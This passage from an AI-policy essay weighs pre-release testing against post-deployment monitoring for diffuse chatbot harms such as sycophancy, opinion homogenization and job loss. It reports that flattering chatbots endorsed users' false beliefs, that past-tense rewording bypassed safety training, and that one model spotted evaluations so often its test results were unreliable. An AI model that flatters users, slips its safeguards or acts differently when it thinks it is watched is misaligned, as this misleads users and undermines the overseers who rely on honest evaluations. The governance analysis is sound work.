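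Mergers present a similar problem. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities whose effects become clear only after they begin, when undoing them is costly. They identify the conditions under which a regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider its approval. A regulator has much less reason to make that commitment for a chatbot update that the developer can reverse overnight.

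A release can cause permanent harm even if the developer can withdraw it. Withdrawing the flattering version would not return the man's \$40,000 or restore a friendship that someone had ended on its advice.

### Consent to a public trial

Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". One objection is that this enrolls the public in a trial without their consent. Volunteers in a drug trial know they are taking part, can leave, and have some protection from independent reviewers. OpenAI had not announced its April 2025 update, so many of the people who received it did not know that anything had changed.

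*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that societies have tended to manage the risks of scientific research better than those of deployed technology. One reason is that research is easier to control, partly because funding can come with conditions, such as protections for human subjects. Under such protections, a company can face stricter requirements for testing a chatbot on 1,000 paid volunteers than for releasing it to 500 million people.

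A defender of monitoring can reply that every new product has unknown faults, and that nobody calls buying a new model of car a medical experiment. This reply is fair for faults that no reasonable test would have found, but less convincing if the developer knew of a suitable test and skipped it because users would reveal the answer for free. The objection is therefore strongest against releasing a model without running an available test. Once the model is in use, not monitoring it would leave people just as exposed and make the harm harder to stop.

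The objection also applies to some pre-release tests. Users in an A/B test often do not know that they are in one. Opt-in trials and experiments with paid participants are better in this respect. Guerreiro and colleagues give Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, as an example of a deliberately restricted release. Anthropic made the Claude Mythos model available to a limited group to learn about its risks first.

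However, users cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. If a chatbot tells a man that his wife is wrong about everything, she bears part of the harm without having opened the app. The trainee whom the accounting firm never hired did not consent either. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected among the standards risk managers use to judge whether a risk is acceptable, but that standard is hard to apply to harms that spread this widely.

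A developer can at least use the rule to calculate the net loss from respecting the objection. In the fast sycophancy case, adding the test produces a net loss of 3. A developer that thought people should not be exposed to a fault it could have looked for might reasonably accept that loss.

### Unequal harms and rights

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across many. In the worked cases, the developer and its customers bear much of the loss from holding a release, but the weekly harm may fall on people who gain nothing from the model.

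A regulator could give some people's losses extra weight. If half of the weekly harm in the fast sycophancy case fell on children, and the regulator counted that half twice, the weekly harm would rise from 100 to 150. The expected gain would be 7, and the test would be worth adding. This kind of adjustment has some precedent in the US, where, according to Koessler and colleagues, oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

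Extra weights are not enough if some wrongs should not be traded for money at all. The rule, for example, counts only the damage that follows an attempt at manipulation, so it leaves out process harm. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) include inequality, unwelcome changes in social norms and severe harm to human rights among the risks that developers should treat as intolerable. Their first draft covered only the misuse of dangerous capabilities, but workshops and policy debates persuaded them to add cumulative effects, such as unmitigated workplace automation and large-scale discrimination.

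Older industries combine fixed limits with cost-benefit reasoning. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries apply a principle that requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further step is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

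For AI, the upper limit could be a list of things a model must never do, such as helping to radicalize people, however much is lost through delay. The decision rule would then apply only to less serious harms, and the standard of gross disproportion would make it stricter. In the fast sycophancy case, testing loses 6.5 and gains 3.5. A loss less than twice the gain is probably not grossly disproportionate, so a regulator using that standard would require the test. Critics of the principle, also cited by Koessler and colleagues, consider it vague and say it can discourage innovation.

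### Uncertainty about the size of the harm

The weekly harm, $h$, is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody knows how much money people lose each week because of undeserved praise. For homogenization, $h$ may even be negative, because people's opinions may be growing alike because they are better informed.

A developer can instead work backwards by asking how large the harm would have to be to justify a test. In the slow sycophancy case, it would have to be about 36 a week. The developer need not know whether the true figure is 60 or 300, because the test is worth adding either way. Above about 333, even a clean result would not be reassuring enough, and the developer should hold every release. For the better manipulation test, the harm would have to exceed about 81. This method works well when the plausible estimates all lead to the same decision. If they range from 5 to 500, it shows only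 that the decision depends on an unknown figure.

Raman and colleagues advise leaving a margin of safety in that situation. They want thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and would rather prevent an intolerable harm than respond to it afterwards. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), one reason to act early on poor information is that a later, better-informed response may no longer work in a system where effects spread and reinforce one another. This could happen if chatbots learned from users who had already adopted the chatbots' opinions.

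These arguments are more persuasive when a precaution is a small burden than when it is a large one. A test that costs 2 needs little evidence to justify it. Holding back a useful model for a year only because it might cause harm could deprive people of large benefits, and the estimate of that loss would also be uncertain.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) presents two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma: predicting a technology's effects as early as possible, and keeping regulation flexible enough to change as people learn. A developer that cannot predict the harm can still respond to it faster. In the sycophancy case, cutting the response time from four weeks to one prevents three-quarters of the harm from any flattering release, however much harm occurs each week.

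Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform release decisions without determining them, because the estimates are still unreliable. The same applies to this rule, which is most useful for finding out which number a disagreement depends on. For example, two people who disagree about a sycophancy test may find that they agree about the harm and differ only on how quickly monitoring would catch it.

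### The developer's interest in the cheaper stage

Developers usually supply most of these numbers, and they have a financial interest in the result. They pay for the test and much of the delay, while other people bear most of the harm. In the slow sycophancy case, a developer that considered only its own losses would not add the test unless at least 36% of the harm fell on the developer itself.

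Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, analyze this conflict of interest for risky products in general. In their model, an unregulated firm would release its product immediately without testing it and never withdraw it. This follows from the assumption that the firm earns the same whether the product is safe or harmful, because customers cannot tell the difference. Real companies have reputations to protect, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update without being ordered to. But the assumption fits a steady level of sycophancy fairly well, because people rate flattering replies highly and keep coming back.

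Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about harms that users overlook. Users who notice that a product harms them will pay less for it, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. If they do not notice, the developer lacks that reason and releases more than is good for society. The model also assumes that developers are more optimistic than the public about the risks, so a developer could underestimate the harm in good faith.

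Making developers pay for damage after release could correct their incentives, but it works poorly for diffuse harms. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that fines and lawsuits deter less when nobody can measure the damage or trace it to a particular model. This strengthens the case for requirements before release. Guerreiro and colleagues favor mandatory trials followed by a regulator's approval.

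A developer that wanted to avoid a test could weaken the case for it without lying about the harm. It could claim that monitoring would catch a fault in one week instead of four, which would reverse the sycophancy decision and be hard for an outsider to check. It could also exaggerate the cost of delay. If it gave that cost as 150 instead of 50, the expected gain in the slow case would fall to 17.5 and the expected cost would rise to 15.5, so the test would barely be worth adding.

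*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the same temptation in fisheries. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued that people overexploit fish stocks partly because nobody is sure how much fishing a stock can bear, and political pressure favors optimistic estimates.

Koessler and colleagues suggest setting limits before the results are in, so that a company cannot decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. They acknowledge that this gives the company a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Outsiders could detect some of this by comparing forecasts with later events. If a developer predicted a response time of one week but its last three faults took two months to correct, a regulator should assume two months.

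## Objections to a fixed division, and ways to combine the two stages

A fixed division would assign each harm permanently to one stage. For example, a developer would always test for sycophancy before release and always leave homogenization to monitoring afterwards. But a harm can change stage, as sycophancy did when OpenAI promised launch-blocking tests for it after the GPT-4o episode. Supporters of clear assignments reasonably point out that testing time is limited, someone has to be accountable for each harm, and companies want to know their duties in advance.

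### Testing and monitoring as a continuum

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, reject a strict choice between evaluation before and after deployment, and call the two "a continuum of iterative oversight". They write about whether AI systems treat social groups fairly, but their argument applies to any harm that depends on who uses a model and for what. Before deployment, testers have to guess who the users will be and what they will use the model for. Evidence from use corrects these guesses, and the earlier tests provide a baseline for interpreting that evidence.

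The boundary between the two stages is also hard to place. Raman, Shen and colleagues list A/B tests among the methods for use after deployment, although these tests take place before the new version reaches the general public. A law that required tests "before deployment" would have to specify whether A/B tests count. Otherwise, a company could comply by testing the new version on several million of its customers.

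The stages overlap in time too. A developer is usually monitoring one version of a chatbot while testing the next. If monitoring finds that the current version flattered a man about his café, the developer can turn that conversation into a test question for the next version.

Supporters of a fixed division can reply that a developer with three weeks until launch cannot measure every harm at every point on a continuum. They can also argue that if every harm is supposed to be measured at every stage, it is unclear who is responsible when one goes unmeasured.

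Raman, Shen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by assigning duties to companies instead of harms to stages. They distinguish providers, which make a model available to others, from deployers, which build it into a product. A provider would study how its training decisions affect the model's later behavior, and disclose which businesses use the model. A deployer would disclose what people use its product for and how the product personalizes its replies, and would evaluate it in that setting. For the letting agent's chatbot, the provider would check whether the model invents rival tenants when instructed to get visitors to sign. The agent would check what the chatbot tells visitors. A small letting agency could hardly do this alone, and the paper accepts that regulators should avoid overburdening companies with few resources.

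The continuum view is a good objection to assigning a whole harm to one stage, but it does not rule out a deadline for a particular measurement. A regulator could require a developer to measure the similarity of its model's answers before each launch, and to report once a year how many people ask the model about politics. Duties like these can be as predictable as a fixed list of harms.

### The evaluation gap

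Even a well-timed test can predict little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before deployment and how they behave in the real world. They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to, for example because a model can find shortcuts to the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Second, benchmark scores do not reliably predict what happens with real users. Third, testers cannot anticipate every failure. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

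One example from Bengio and colleagues is close to sycophancy. Language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues conclude from this that some harms appear only during deployment. But the researchers who found these errors did so by testing the models, so a developer could find them before release by asking similar questions. The example is therefore stronger evidence that developers use the wrong tests than that testing before release can't find these harms.

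Even a suitable test can give different results in different formats. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that results in one format do not predict the size of the difference. If a model flattered users in 12% of open-ended conversations but chose the flattering reply in 22% of multiple-choice questions, a developer with a limit of 15% could pass or fail it by choosing the format. The paper recommends testing models in all the set-ups that developers and their customers plan to use.

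Models are also increasingly able to recognize tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside testing organization. The model remarked so often on being evaluated that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

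People mostly worry that models that recognize a test might hide dangerous capabilities or intentions, but recognition could distort results for diffuse harms too. A model might be candid about a business plan in a test and flattering in use. A tidy plan followed by a request for an opinion is probably easier to recognize as a test than a real conversation with digressions and spelling mistakes. Casper and Mindermann suggest removing the cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behavior during it.

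Defenders of mandatory tests can reply that even an imperfect test creates a record. If a developer measured a high rate of flattery and launched anyway, a regulator could ask why. This is an advantage, but only if the score reflects how the model behaves in use. If models recognized the test, years of good scores would shield the developer from criticism while leaving users unprotected. Developers who are required to test should therefore also be required to compare the results with what happens in use.

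### When nobody is monitoring

Leaving a harm to monitoring works only if somebody is collecting the evidence. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the necessary information into three kinds. The table applies this scheme to the café and the accounting firm.

| Information | Example | Who usually holds it | Main gap |
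|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model usage | How many accounting firms use a model, and how heavily | Model hosts, the companies that run models on their servers | Surveys ask whether firms use AI, but say little about how much |
| Application usage | How often people ask about opening a café, and what the chatbot replies | Companies that make the applications | Conversations are private, and companies choose what to publish |
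| Impacts and incidents | How many of the cafés fail, and how many trainees firms hire | Statistics agencies, researchers and the people affected each hold a part | Few records connect an outcome to the use of AI |

OpenAI holds the first two kinds of information for ChatGPT because it develops the model, hosts it and runs the application. Often, several companies split these roles. For example, Microsoft hosts a model that the French company Mistral developed, and other businesses build applications on it and expect Microsoft to keep their data confidential. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no large company has usage records.

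Stein and colleagues argue that governments should link the three kinds of information because each reveals little by itself. A labor ministry that knows only that firms are hiring fewer trainees cannot tell whether AI is responsible. If it also knew which kinds of firm used AI most, and for which tasks, it could at least check whether hiring had fallen most where firms used AI for trainees' work.

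Much of this information is still missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of AI developers, found that use and impact after deployment were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures showing that fewer than half of organizations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitor their live AI systems for accuracy, misuse or drift (a gradual change in performance). Those that do may not be looking for diffuse harms. For example, a company can check that its chatbot gives accurate answers without checking whether customers have come to depend on it.

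Governments have begun to set up incident reporting systems, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. These systems are poorly suited to harms that build up without any one incident. Companies also have little reason to fill this gap voluntarily when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as Bengio and colleagues note.

Sometimes the evidence is public but nobody has the job of reading it. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on the problem. The researchers already knew which subject had turned out to matter. A monitor reading the forum at the time would have seen many other worrying trends, some of which came to nothing. But following up a few false leads would have done little harm compared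 with missing the warning for six months.

Counting reports is not enough, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* with the example of self-driving cars. Companies testing the cars in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged, but they drove different routes in different conditions, so nobody could tell from the reports whose cars were safer. Complaints about chatbots have the same weakness. If chatbot A receives 200 complaints of flattery from 100 million users and chatbot B receives 100 from 10 million, B's complaint rate is five times A's even though it received half as many. Even the rates could mislead if people mostly use A for programming and B for personal advice.

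Supporters of a fixed division can fairly say that these failures come from vague assignments and that more precise ones would remedy them. A regulator that left homogenization to monitoring could specify who is responsible, what data they would receive, when they would report and what result would require action. Getting the data might require legal powers. Stein and colleagues suggest the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 as a model, because it lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. They also warn that such powers can threaten users' privacy and expose commercially sensitive information, so a ministry should ask only for totals by industry or region where these are enough.

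### The comparison with medicines

Medicine has long combined testing and monitoring. Researchers study a new drug in the laboratory, then in small trials, and then in larger ones before a regulator approves it. Monitoring continues after approval because trials miss some side effects, especially in groups that few trials include.

Reports of problems after release can also change later trials. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of medical device problems recorded failures linked to patients' race, which informed new official guidelines on including a representative range of people in device trials. Similarly, if monitoring showed that a chatbot flattered teenagers more than adults, its developer could add questions typical of teenagers to the next test. Casper and Mindermann recommend borrowing the earlier stages of medical testing too, with trials of chatbots' effects on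 mental health that start small and expand gradually.

One limit of the comparison is that a company tests a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose, whereas chatbot developers deliberately leave the range of uses open. A trial of a chatbot's business advice would therefore reveal little about its advice on marriage or medication. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that established standards call for developers to state a system's intended use, and that developers of general-purpose AI also have to consider uses they did not intend. Most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

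Frequent updates also make it harder to accumulate evidence about a chatbot. A drug's active ingredient usually stays the same for as long as the drug is on sale, but a two-year study of a chatbot might cover a dozen versions and reach conclusions about none of them. Quick corrections to a live chatbot partly make up for this, but they are limited because there is no time to retrain the whole model, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*.

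The untreated comparison group is the hardest part of a drug trial to copy. Volunteers might agree to avoid chatbots for a few weeks, but probably not for years, and AI would still affect them through other people. Researchers can sometimes construct a substitute. Lin and colleagues describe a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars with benchmarks for human drivers. Such benchmarks are possible because there are records of ordinary crashes, but nobody keeps comparable records of how often friends and bank managers encourage people to open cafés that are likely to fail.

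Some harms, such as homogenization, would not appear at all in a trial modeled on those run with patients. Homogenization is more like antibiotic resistance than like a side effect. A trial can show that an antibiotic cures the people who take it, but the spread of resistance depends on how many people take it and how often.

Medicine also does less to monitor its own AI tools than the comparison suggests. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

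### A combined design for sycophancy

A developer can use both stages to measure the same harm. Suppose it wants to know how often the next version of its chatbot will praise weak business plans. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before release, the developer gives the current and new versions the same 500 plans, all of which experienced lenders consider weak. The current version praises 20% of them and the new one 30%. The developer also needs a baseline from real use, so it samples conversations in which people described weak plans to the current version. It finds praise in only 10% of these, perhaps because users often ask for criticism.

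Next, the developer writes down what the test predicts. If praise rises in the same proportion in use as it did in the test, the new version's rate will be

$$10\% \times \frac{30}{20} = 15\%$$

Lin and colleagues propose an evaluation contract, which sets out what an evaluator is measuring, under which conditions, how often the event could have happened and what the result will be compared with. Here, the contract might state that the new version will praise between 12% and 18% of the weak plans that people describe to it in English during a four-week trial, compared with 10% for the current version. The developer also decides not to launch a version with a rate above 18%.

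Writing down the standard beforehand makes it harder to change later. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica, a news organization, argued that the tool was biased because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that a given score was equally reliable for each racial group. They reached opposite conclusions from the same data because they defined fairness differently.

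The developer then gives the new version to a randomly chosen 5% of users for four weeks. Judges who do not know which version they are reading score 1,000 relevant conversations from each group. They find praise in 22% of the new version's conversations and in 10% of the old version's, the same as before. The margin of error on the 22% is less than three percentage points, so chance does not explain the difference from the forecast. A change in what users ask does not explain it either, because that would have affected both groups. The test correctly predicted that the new version would flatter users more, but it underestimated how much. The developer would have launched on the basis of the test alone, but the trial result exceeds its own limit, so it must hold the release.

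To find out what the test missed, the developer divides the conversations by whether the chatbot had stored memories of the user. Half of the sample falls in each group. The new version praised 14% of plans when it had no memories and 30% when it did. The original test had used only new accounts, so the developer adds plans with invented user histories and runs both versions again. It also keeps the original 500 plans so that it can still compare scores with earlier releases.

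The developer needs to check the revised test by using it to predict results for another version. The developer adjusted the test to fit one set of results, so a good fit to those results proves very little. Weidinger and colleagues give a similar example from programming. If monitoring showed that an AI system wrote working code that users often misunderstood, its developer could start testing whether the code was easy to read.

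So far the design measures praise but not lost savings. A follow-up survey of both groups a year later could show whether the two are linked. If 2% of the group with the old version and 2.5% of the other group had opened a business and lost money, the developer would need about 14,000 responses from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could collect that many, although people whose businesses had failed might be less willing to respond. No developer would delay a launch for a year to get this result, but it would help show whether the rate of praise is worth measuring.

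Outsiders should be able to check the developer's work, since the developer has an interest in the conclusion. The developer could give its prediction to a regulator before the trial begins and let an independent auditor score a sample of the conversations. The auditor would need special access to them, because outside researchers can usually see only a system's replies to their own prompts.

### Evidence that should change a harm's stage

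A developer should test for a harm before release, as well as monitor it afterwards, once monitoring has found the harm and the developer can reproduce the behavior behind it with fixed prompts or paid participants. For example, emotional dependence on chatbots develops over months of use, but developers can use a benchmark like Huang and colleagues' to check before release for replies that encourage it. The case for a test is stronger if monitoring took a long time to find the harm, or if the next release will be hard to withdraw.

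The test should also have a record of correct predictions before it can block launches. Suppose the developer uses it to predict only whether each new version will flatter more or less in use than the one before. A worthless test would be right about half the time, so it would have a one in eight chance of being right about three releases in a row and about a 3% chance of being right about five. A company with four major releases a year would need more than a year to test five predictions. It could shorten the wait by including minor updates or pooling results with other developers. Until then, it could still treat a very bad result as a reason to run a small trial before full release.

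If a test's predictions repeatedly fail, the developer should stop using it to block launches and rely on trials and monitoring while it looks for a better test. A long run of excellent scores may mean that the developer has solved the problem, that the questions have become too easy, or that the models have learned to recognize them. Monitoring can help distinguish these explanations. If it also finds very little flattery, the developer can run the test less often. It should keep monitoring, though, because otherwise it would have no way of learning that the problem had returned.

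For labor displacement, the most useful evidence would be a series of task scores that correctly predicted, before several releases, in which occupations hiring would fall. That would justify requiring developers to send the scores to governments before each launch. It would not be enough to justify blocking a launch, because that decision also depends on how many jobs the delay would save. For homogenization, researchers could check whether how strongly a model influenced its users' opinions in an experiment predicted a later narrowing of opinion in surveys.

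Supporters of a fixed division fairly object that frequent changes would make companies' duties unpredictable. A regulator could address this by reviewing which harms are assigned to each stage once a year, under criteria published in advance, and changing the assignments between reviews only for a serious, newly discovered harm.
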